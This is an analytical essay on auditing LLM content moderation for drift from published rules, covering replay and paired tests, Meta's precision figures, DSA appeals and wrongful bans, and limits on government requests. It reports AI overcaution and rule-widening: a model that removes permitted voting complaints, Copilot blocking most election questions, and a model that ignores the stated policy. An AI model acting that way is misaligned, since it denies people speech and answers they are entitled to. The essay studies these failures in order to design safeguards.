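If the same caution does carry over to moderation, it would be harder to trace than the White House's pressure on Facebook in 2021, which left emails that investigators could later obtain. A model that had learned to avoid offending the Thai king would do so without any message from Bangkok, and a platform using it might not know that it treated criticism of some governments differently. The platform could test for this by giving the model the same critical post several times and changing only the leader's name.

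## How to test whether a model still applies the published rule

A replay test runs the same posts through the old and new versions of a model or policy prompt, so any difference in their decisions comes from the moderation system, not from changes in what users write. People then judge the posts that got different decisions.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, already does something similar with a language model that estimates how common rule-breaking posts are. This work used to take three human labellers per post. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) explains that staff periodically rerun the same model and prompt on a fixed reference set to look for technical faults, and separately test the model on new posts. These tests apply to a measurement tool, not to decisions to remove posts.

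A full check for drift needs more steps, and no platform is known to carry out all of them.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Fix the text of the public rule and its exclusions | Proposal |
| Build a frozen set of posts | In use at Pinterest, for measurement |
| Include posts just outside the rule, sorted by subject, language and political side | Proposal |
| Record the model version, full prompt and threshold | Partly in use at Pinterest |
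| Rerun the set at every change | In use at Pinterest for model updates |
| Have people judge the changed decisions without knowing which version made them | Proposal |
| Swap only the party, country or speaker | In use by researchers; a proposal for platforms |
| Test fresh posts | In use at Pinterest; Meta samples removed posts |
| Publish the changed decisions | Proposal; Meta publishes overall accuracy |

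### The rule and the frozen set

The platform starts by saving a dated copy of the public rule. The rule in the Hill Road example bans false statements about when, where or how people can vote, and exempts opinions and complaints. Reviewers in the test should use only the saved copy. If they used the latest internal guidance, they could not detect that it had drifted from the public rule.

The frozen set needs clear violations, ordinary posts and many posts just outside the rule, because a widening rule covers those first. For the voting rule, the posts just outside it would include complaints about queues, jokes about voting twice, true reports of closed polling stations, and posts that quote a false claim to correct it. Palla and colleagues recommend a similar library of difficult cases, such as satire and regional references. The platform should also save the evidence for each post, such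 as the election office's notice that Hill Road had reopened, so that reviewers don't have to guess what was true that day.

Results for each subject, language and political side matter more than the overall result. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing language model software, builds on an earlier study of toxicity detection that recommended tracking groups of related cases instead of single answers or overall averages.

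### Recording the version

The record should contain everything that can affect a decision: the exact model, the complete prompt, the removal threshold, any randomness setting and the number of posts in each prompt. The complete prompt includes any instructions above the policy. For example, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that a line giving the model a political persona shifts the opinions it expresses. Neumann and colleagues want platforms to test how changes at every level of the prompt stack affect decisions.

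Some systems also look up past cases. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It finds the most similar posts in a library of past cases and classifies the new post by a vote among their labels. Staff change the policy by relabeling cases and adjusting how similar a post must be for each case to count. A record of only the model and prompt would not show these changes.

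Pinterest saves each version of its policies and prompts, keeps the same model version where it can, and checks every model update against a reference set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calls this check "non-negotiable", because the share of violations found differed between models by ten percentage points or more. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatic reruns whenever the model, the prompt or the documents the model draws on change. A platform that rents its model should also rerun the reference set on a schedule, since suppliers can change a model without telling customers. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests continuous monitoring for that reason.

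The platform should save every answer too, because a supplier may withdraw the old model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares how two releases of xAI's Grok discussed abortion in February and July 2026. The comparison was possible only because the researcher had kept the earlier scripts and conversations.

The platform also needs to run each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol summarise 5,000 posts five times each. For 11.6% of the safe posts, the five most similar past cases were not the same in every run, though the system's overall accuracy hardly changed. The platform could also test a few rewordings that keep the policy's meaning. If changing a comma alters 200 decisions, it is less surprising when a model update alters the same number.

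### A worked example

Suppose the platform runs both versions on 10,000 posts. The old version removes 300 and the new one removes 390.

| | New version removes | New version keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version removes | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Old version keeps | 150 | 9,550 | 9,700 |
| Total | 390 | 9,610 | 10,000 |

The totals show 90 extra removals, but 210 decisions changed. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing paired yes-or-no results, uses only those 210. If the two versions were equally strict, about 105 posts should have moved in each direction. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which uses the test to compare prompts, gives the formula, where *b* and *c* are the numbers of changes in each direction:

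$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(150-60)^2}{150+60} = \frac{8100}{210} \approx 38.6$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value as high as 38.6 less than once in a billion. The new version is therefore stricter on these posts, but the test doesn't show whether its stricter decisions are correct.

People should review the changed posts whatever the statistic is, because even a low value would not rule out an important change. If 105 posts had switched from kept to removed and another 105 from removed to kept, the statistic would be zero, even though the new version might have started removing complaints and keeping false claims.

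The platform mixes the 210 changed posts with a similar number of unchanged ones and shows them to reviewers in random order, along with the saved evidence. The reviewers judge only whether each post breaks the saved rule, without seeing either version's decision. Depending on their answers, the 38.6 could have very different explanations.

| Reviewers' findings | Better detection | Wider rule |
|---|---|---|
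| Newly removed posts that break the rule | 135 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Newly removed posts that the rule allows | 15 | 120, including 100 complaints about queues |
| Newly kept posts that the rule allows | 45 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Change in wrongful removals | 30 fewer | 75 more |

The new version finds false claims that the old one missed, which is better detection, but it has also stopped applying the exemption for complaints, which widens the rule. The 100 complaints are the best evidence of the wider rule, because a model that had only become less reliable would probably make more scattered mistakes.

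Real results may fall in between, so the platform should decide beforehand which results would make it hold back an update. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who use models to label text, recommends setting such limits in advance. It also suggests 100 test items for most purposes, which is far too few here because only about two decisions in every 100 changed in the example.

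Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of posts needed. For a shift as large as the one in the example, it comes to about 2,000:

$$N^* = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.0209}{0.009^2} \approx 2{,}000$$

Here 0.009 is the net rise in removals (90 in 10,000), and 0.0209 is the variance of the difference between the two versions' decisions, which is close to the share of decisions that changed. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift.

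So 10,000 posts are plenty for the whole set, but 500 posts in Swahili are too few for a separate result. At the same rates of change, about eight would be newly removed and three newly kept, a difference that could easily happen by chance. The platform would need around 2,000 posts in each group it wanted to check this closely. With fewer, it could detect only larger shifts.

The formula also assumes that the posts are independent. If the 150 newly removed posts all repeat one rumour, they are closer to one changed decision than to 150. Kotawala found a similar problem in a public ranking of language models. Four of the nine comparisons between neighbouring models had too few questions to settle which model was better, and the number rose to six after Kotawala allowed for questions on the same subject being related. Testing many groups also creates false alarms. With 40 groups and a 5% threshold,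 about two would seem to have changed even if nothing had.

### Swapping one detail

A paired test uses two versions of a post that differ in one detail. One might read, "Two-hour queue at Hill Road. The Democrats clearly don't want us voting," while the other blames the Republicans. Both are complaints, so both should stay up.

Suppose the platform tests 1,000 such pairs, and the model removes only the post about Democrats in 31 pairs and only the post about Republicans in nine. McNemar's test statistic is then (31 − 9)² / 40, or 12.1. This is good evidence of uneven enforcement, but it is evidence of drift only if the gap has grown since the previous version.

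Researchers already use this method on chatbots. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) examined how often Microsoft's Copilot blocked election questions. The overall rates for European Union (EU) and US elections differed by only 2%, but that comparison hid most of the difference. When the researchers swapped EU and US terms within the same questions, Copilot blocked 71.8% of the EU versions and 91% of the US ones.

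Who makes a claim can affect a model's judgment as much as the claim's subject does. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models agreed less with the same statements when the researchers attributed them to a person from China. *Polistemics* (2026) replaces real party names with labels such as "Party A", which helps to separate a model's reaction to the party from its reaction to the evidence.

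A swap must not change whether the post is true. In Britain, "Labour won the 2024 election" is true and "the Conservatives won the 2024 election" is false, so a model should treat them differently. Country swaps also need care where local law requires different decisions.

The platform can also keep the post the same and change the rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 265 images. A medical picture, for example, might be acceptable under a policy for health education but not under one for a family website. The paper scored models on F1, the usual measure of catching violations without false alarms, and on whether they changed their verdicts correctly when the policy changed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, scored 61.0 out of 100 on F1 but only 2.4 on the second measure. GPT-5.4 scored 57.8 and 45.5. Judged on F1 alone, the small model would have looked better,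 even though it mostly ignored the policy.

For the voting rule, the platform could copy the prompt, delete the sentence that exempts complaints, and run both versions on the same complaints. If the model removes the same ones each time, the exemption isn't affecting its decisions.

### Limits of a frozen set

Old posts don't contain new slang or rumours. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech and found that fixed tests gave different results from tests that accounted for changes in language. A platform should therefore sample new posts every few months, including posts that stayed up, and run both versions on them.

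The correct answer for an old post can also change, as it did when Facebook lifted its ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made. The platform should then create a new version of the test set and keep the old one, so it can tell whether the model or the correct answer changed.

Reviewers also make mistakes and disagree. In a blind check of Song and colleagues' test, people gave the expected answer for 88% of the cases in one half and 90% in the other. Reviewers who were wrong a tenth of the time could still distinguish a count of 135 violations out of 150 from a count of 30, but not a count of 80 from a count of 70. The platform should report disputed posts separately instead of forcing a verdict. Xiaohongshu's moderators had to redo their labels unless a second, blind review agreed with more than 95% of a sample. That makes labels consistent, but moderators may all learn the same mistaken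 reading of the rule.

Engineers who can see the frozen set may adjust the prompt until the model passes, without improving its decisions on other posts. Keeping part of the set secret and replacing it regularly would reduce this risk. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) gives similar advice about a system that classifies the company's data for privacy purposes. It recommends keeping evaluation separate from improvement, with frozen reference sets, human-reviewed labels, and tests that check whether new versions do worse. Meta could apply the same methods to moderation.

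A platform may also widen its rule openly. If it announces that complaints about voting are no longer exempt, the model should start removing them. Reviewers should then judge the changed decisions against both the old and new texts. Most of the 120 items removed in the wider-rule example would break the new text but not the old one, which is the pattern to expect from an authorised expansion. Reviewers would need to make the same comparison for a change such as Meta's in March 2026, when it said it would remove QAnon and Antifa content only in combination with signs of a threat.

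Lu and colleagues built a test set of this kind, with 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women. A policy revision changed the correct label for 10,000 of them. A model fine-tuned for the task found, on average, 76.6% of the posts in each category under the old policy but only 65.6% under the new one, probably because it kept applying parts of the old policy. The researchers' own system, with its cases relabelled, fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%.

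### What Meta measures

Meta says it tests models before using them and watches them afterwards for "unexpected changes in performance". Its main published measure of wrongful enforcement is precision, which is how often its actions against posts are correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of these posts against the company's policies. Sometimes two people label a post, and a third settles any disagreement.

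Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures for the share of removals that were correct, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put them at around 91% and 92% by the end of June 2026. These figures are useful for estimating how often removals were mistaken, roughly one in ten, but they are a poor test for drift from the published rule.

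Suppose that in the worked example, 240 of the old version's 300 removals were correct, a precision of 80%. In the wider-rule case, 255 of the new version's 390 removals are correct under the saved rule, so precision falls to 65%. But if the people labelling the sample have also adopted the wider reading, they will count the 120 extra removals as correct. Measured precision will then rise to 96%, and the platform will report an improvement that was caused by the drift in its rule.

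Replacing the labellers with AI would not solve this problem. Meta has begun using AI to help measure how common violations are, but a model used for this could miss the moderating model's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones.

Meta already collects some of the more detailed figures that a drift test needs. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says the company measures precision separately for different harms before adding up its wrongful removals, partly to see whether a change to its systems or policies has caused more mistakes. Meta also checks directly for one kind of drift by reviewing banned accounts to make sure it isn't enforcing policies that no longer exist.

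To let outsiders see drift in its decisions about posts, Meta would need to publish how many of them changed in each direction at every model update, along with the blind reviewers' findings for each subject and language. It could still withhold the secret part of the test set and the exact thresholds, since releasing them would help spammers. Pinterest keeps its violation rates and its model's accuracy on each policy confidential, but publishes its method with simulated data. Outsiders can use this to check the calculations and whether the method works, but not whether Pinterest's model has drifted.

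## Appeals, outside audits and limits on government requests

A replay test can show that a new model has started removing complaints about queues at polling stations, but it doesn't restore the posts or force the platform to act. Those remedies require appeals, outside inspection of the system, rules for officials who want to influence it, and limits on what it may cover. Governments and platforms have tried all of these in some form, mostly before platforms used language models for much of their moderation.

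### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has unusually detailed rules on appeals. Suppose a platform's model removes an EU resident's post that reads "Two-hour queue at Hill Road. They clearly don't want us voting".

| Article | What the platform must do | What this means for the author |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give clear and specific reasons, including any use of automation in finding the post or deciding on it | The author learns that software applied the ban on false claims about voting |
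| 20 | Hear complaints free of charge for at least six months, under qualified staff and not solely by automated means | A person must have some part in the answer |
| 21 | Engage in good faith with a certified independent dispute body | An outsider can find the removal wrong but can't order the platform to reverse it |
| 15 | Publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation | The author can look up an average, but probably not the error rate for complaints about voting |

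Article 20 requires that decisions on appeals be "not solely" automated, but a reviewer who approves hundreds of machine decisions an hour could meet that requirement. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures they publish under Article 15 by language, but the Act doesn't require a breakdown by subject or model version. A model could therefore get much worse at judging vaccine posts without any visible change in the published figures.

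### How often appeals succeed

Users who complain to a platform win fairly often. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own filings for the second half of 2025 and finds that the platforms reversed their decisions, at least in part, in response to 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 46.2% for TikTok and 9.6% for YouTube.

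Users choose which decisions to appeal, so these figures are not error rates. YouTube's low figure doesn't prove that it moderates better than TikTok, since a platform that reviews its decisions carelessly will also reverse few of them. YouTube also suspended about 1.5 million users from its complaints system for filing manifestly unfounded complaints.

Few users take their disputes to outside bodies. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to get this far, or that platforms may review their own decisions too leniently.

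Maynard's figure is probably high because it includes cases that users won by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform did not send the disputed material, so the user won by default. Where the Centre could see the material, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. Counting the defaults as wins raises that to 88%, close to Maynard's figure.

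Users who win by default are often no better off. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the outcome matched the recommendation of User Rights, a German dispute body, in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but about 13% at Meta's platforms. Some of these researchers work for User Rights, which benefits from wider compliance, but self-interest can't easily explain such a large gap.

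Misinformation was among the five subjects that users disputed most at Appeals Centre Europe, but the Centre reviewed only 12 removals under misinformation rules, far too few to reveal drift. Its decisions took 65 days on average, so the Hill Road post would come back two months after the election. The Centre also judges posts against the platform's current policies, so it would have little reason to object if a platform had openly dropped its exemption for complaints.

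### Wrongful bans and automated appeals at Meta

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged their Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Hanson appealed, but a week later Meta refused, telling her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case, drawing on reporting by The New York Times.

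Constantin describes that appeal as automated. Meta has said that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, so either Hanson's case was an exception or her appeal never reached that stage. Because she lives in the EU, Article 20 entitled her to a decision that wasn't fully automated. It also requires platforms to tell people whose complaints fail that they can go to an outside body, which is hard to reconcile with the sentence Meta sent her.

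Other users describe similar trouble. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but had no success until the Times intervened. A Toronto woman could reach only AI chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human after* (2026). More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

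Meta replied that its older tools, not its new ones, had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. That may mean language models didn't make the original mistakes, but it doesn't explain why appeals failed to correct them. The petition and the press reports can't show how common wrongful bans are. Appeals Centre Europe overturned only 35% of the suspensions where it saw the underlying material, but it saw that material in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases.

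In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The case concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board upheld the ban. It received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission, many from people who said they had lost accounts without understanding why. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments.

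The Board said that users in such cases should learn what part automation and any government request played in a ban, and should be able to argue their case in writing. It also said that an appeal is not effective if the platform reruns the same automated process with the same inputs. Platforms should prioritize human review for borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

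These are good principles, but the Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. The case was also a poor test of wrongful bans, since Meta chose it and the user had plainly made threats. It better shows whose complaints get human attention, because Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, much as Rodney got her accounts back only after a newspaper called.

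In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let users challenge decisions effectively. On 30 November 2026, more than two years after the Act began to apply in full, the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) explains that, within four months, users who appeal will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files.

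A text box for submitting evidence helps only if somebody reads what users write in it. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) quotes Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. She wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and how much of that work software will do. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant. But it has no other open case on Meta's moderation or complaints system.

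Canada's privacy commissioner obtained a similar promise from Meta on 3 December, after 60 complaints from people locked out of their accounts, according to The Canadian Press' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026). Meta agreed to make appeals easier to find and to keep improving the accuracy of its enforcement. The letter published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) gives Meta six months and states that it is neither an admission nor a finding of wrongdoing. Meta had told the commissioner that it wrongly disabled only a low proportion of accounts.

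### Where human review fails

There are too many posts for people to make every first decision, as platforms often say, but having people review appeals is much more feasible. If a person spent three minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints in Maynard's tally, the work would take about 2.3 million hours, which is roughly 2,500 full-time staff for half a year across all the platforms. At ten minutes each, it would take about 8,300 staff. Finding reviewers for every language would be harder than these totals suggest, but the main obstacle is cost. Constantin reports that Meta laid off thousands of staff in 2026, including people who did this work.

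Hiring reviewers doesn't help if they simply agree with the model. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation, especially when they are rushed, and a language model can give a fluent explanation with each verdict.

Suppose users appeal 1,000 removals, of which 300 were wrong. Reviewers who judge the posts for themselves catch 80% of the mistakes and restore 240 posts. If the platform starts showing reviewers the model's verdict first, and they accept it without much thought half the time, they restore only 120. The reversal rate falls from 24% to 12%, and the platform could claim that its model had become twice as accurate, even though the model still made 300 mistakes.

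A platform can guard against this by having reviewers record a judgement before they see the model's. It can also mix in removals that it already knows are wrong, a kind of check that Lyu and colleagues suggested for radiologists. Both measures slow reviewers down, which is probably worthwhile for account bans and borderline posts but not for obvious spam.

### Who should see the prompts

Appeals correct individual mistakes, so somebody outside the company also has to compare decisions over time.

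The Digital Services Act already gives outsiders some access. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, regulators can demand an explanation of how the platforms' algorithms work, and approved researchers can request data to study risks to society. None of these provisions mentions policy prompts. A workable arrangement for language models might give different people different material.

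| Who | What they would see | What the platform could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Dated rules, the date of each model change, and how many test decisions changed in each direction | Thresholds and the secret test posts |
| Approved researchers | Samples of posts that came down and posts that stayed up, without names | Prompts still in use |
| Auditors and regulators | Every prompt and earlier version, the thresholds, and a way to run their own posts through the system | The model's internal weights |

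Trade secrecy is a weak reason to keep a policy prompt from an auditor. A prompt that restates the public rule contains little that a competitor could use, and the auditor needs to know about any way the prompt differs from the rule. Companies have a better claim to protect the model itself, but an auditor can test it for drift without inspecting it, by submitting posts and recording the verdicts.

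Evasion is a more serious worry, because a published prompt could help people word false claims to get past the model. Platforms could reduce this risk by publishing prompts only after retiring them. Readers would then learn about drift some months late, but still sooner than they learned about most of the episodes of 2020 and 2021.

Platforms have resisted giving researchers even the access to data that the law already requires. The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025 also concerned this access. The Commission has fined X €120 million, partly for refusing researchers access to public data, according to the law firm Matheson.

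Access is also of limited use if the auditor asks the wrong question. Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed CISA's team, and Britain's data protection regulator reviewed the Counter Disinformation Unit, but neither ruled on whether the body it reviewed had exceeded its remit. An auditor who checks a model only against its current prompt would approve any decision that followed the prompt, even if the prompt had drifted from the original rule. The audit therefore has to start from the oldest valid version of the rule. It would be better for a regulator to choose the auditor, because a firm that the platform selects and pays has a reason not to look closely.

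### Rules for government requests

When officials wanted posts removed in 2021, they usually had to name the posts or press for a broad policy change that many employees would hear about. With a language model, one sentence may be enough. For example, a health official might ask a platform to "treat claims that the new vaccine causes fainting as misleading". If an engineer adds those words to the prompt, the model can apply them to every post that day, including accurate accounts from people who fainted. Because the official named no posts, an investigator would find no list of them.

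European law handles formal orders reasonably well. Under Article 9 of the Act, an authority that orders a platform to act against illegal content must name its legal basis, explain why the content is illegal and say how to challenge the order. These requirements don't apply when an official suggests, without issuing an order, that a post breaks the platform's own rules. The gap is large, because platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, according to the European Commission.

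Three rules would cover most of what is missing.

- Officials and platforms should each publish a log of requests, with the date, the office, the wording and what the platform did. Two logs are better than one because a request that appears in only one of them invites questions.
- Every request should name the law that allows the office to make it. British officials would have had trouble doing this, since the minister responsible for their unit named no statute when an MP asked.
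- Officials should not ask a platform to change a rule, prompt, threshold or model unless they publish the request first. They could still argue for a stricter vaccine rule, but in public.

Flags about single posts should go into the log after they are sent, because an election office that finds a fake notice about polling stations needs to reach the platform within the hour. Some requests about crimes would have to stay secret for a time, though a judge could set the date when secrecy ends. Logs should leave out users' names, or they would draw attention to the people they are meant to protect.

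Some evidence suggests that platforms can handle part of this. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta now gives users more specific notice when it removes content after a formal government report under local law. Over a year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These notices don't cover informal government requests.

A log would miss changes that nobody requested, such as a rule that a platform adopts to please officials or a model's learned reluctance to criticise a king. Replay tests and paired tests could still expose such changes. Another drawback is that some officials might go quiet, as federal officials did after the Missouri lawsuit, rather than see every email published.

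### Limits on the mandate itself

Extending a moderation system to a new subject used to take time because people had to label examples first. Now a new prompt is enough, so platforms need a deliberate substitute for that delay.

The simplest limit is a closed list of subjects. For example, the model may judge only claims about voting procedures until somebody with authority adds another subject. Facebook's public list of banned COVID-19 claims resembled a closed list, but staff could keep adding to it. VIGINUM's four conditions are a better example because its analysts can't change them. However, a closed list will sometimes leave out a dangerous falsehood that nobody foresaw.

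Adding a subject to a model's moderation remit should require a new decision, with a published reason and test results on posts about that subject. A good record on scams is no evidence that a model can judge vaccine claims. France did something similar when it sought outside opinions before widening VIGINUM's access to data. A platform could complete this process in a few weeks and use a temporary emergency rule in the meantime.

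Expiry dates put the burden on whoever wants to keep a rule, as they did on the Global Engagement Center's supporters. A prompt could have a date after which the system stops using it unless staff renew it. Renewal could become a formality, so staff should have to review a recent sample of removals before renewing a prompt. Training examples need expiry dates too, or a model may keep enforcing a rule that has lapsed.

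Finally, the people who write a rule should not be the ones who tune the model to enforce it. Otherwise an engineer may widen a rule just to raise a test score. Policy staff should have to approve any prompt edit that changes decisions in a replay test. Only the power to approve changes needs to be separate, because total separation would end the arguments between policy writers and moderators that Neumann and colleagues value.

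### How the safeguards compare

Most of these measures have a precedent, though few of the precedents involve language models.

| Safeguard | Case that tested it | What it changed | How long it took | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside appeal | Appeals Centre Europe | Overturned 59% of the decisions it could review | 65 days on average | 7,378 cases in which platforms sent no material |
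| Outside audit | Inspector general's audit of CISA's work | Put the team's wider subjects on record | The year after CISA reorganised the team | Whether the team had exceeded its remit |
| Forced disclosure | Requests for the British unit's files | Flags fell by 95%, by Big Brother Watch's count | About three years | What platforms did with earlier flags |
| Notice of government reports | Meta's messages to users | More users learned of formal reports | One year | Informal pressure |
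| Court action | Missouri v. Biden | Barred three agencies from threatening platforms over the plaintiffs' posts | Nearly four years | The White House, the FBI and other people's posts |
| Expiry date | Global Engagement Center | Ended its legal authority | Eight years, as planned | Staff who carried on for months afterwards |
| Emergency condition | Facebook's COVID-19 rule | Ended removals where the emergency was over | More than three years | Doubtful claims on the list in the meantime |
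| Closed conditions | VIGINUM | Kept arguments among French people out of its remit, by officials' account | Five years so far | Domestic posts that analysts see while looking for foreign ones |
| Separate judge | India's fact-check unit | Ended the government's power to rule on claims about itself | 17 months | Takedown notices under another law |

Most of the safeguards that depended on someone discovering a problem took years. Meta may change its model several times in one year, so the version responsible for a fault could be replaced long before a court or a records request exposed it. Checks before a new model or prompt goes live therefore matter more than they did when people did the moderation. The Indian case is encouraging because the Supreme Court suspended the unit a day after the government appointed it.

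Critics who wanted the agencies closed would probably welcome the logs and expiry dates. FIRE's complaint that users "have no way to know" whether an official was involved is close to a request for a log. Rubio's objection to "picking anybody" to police disinformation would also apply to auditors and dispute bodies, and a critic could fairly ask who audits them. But closing a government office doesn't constrain a platform's own model, so even someone who agrees with Rubio needs some of the other safeguards.

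Defenders of the agencies could accept most of these measures if they worked quickly. Publishing requests might support their case, since they have long argued that most flags were harmless and that platforms often refused to act on them. They would probably object to the closed list, because a unit limited to foreign interference could not respond to much of an event like the Southport riots.

The package is closest to the procedural view. Douek would presumably put the audits and replay tests ahead of individual appeals, because they examine choices that affect thousands of posts. Huang would care more about a proper explanation and a human decision in hard cases. Neither kind of procedure stops a platform or a legislature from adopting a bad rule, but the closed list and the expiry date at least require it to adopt the rule publicly and renew it publicly to keep it in force.

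Moderation systems that leave judgement to users still need outsiders who can check what software gives those users to judge. X's own AI accounts now write more than half of the Community Notes that appear, and as of March 2026 people who posted on Meta's platforms could not appeal against a note. People who would rather leave judgement to users may think that appeals and audits improve the wrong institution. A note does need fewer safeguards than a removal, because the post stays up and readers can disagree with the note.
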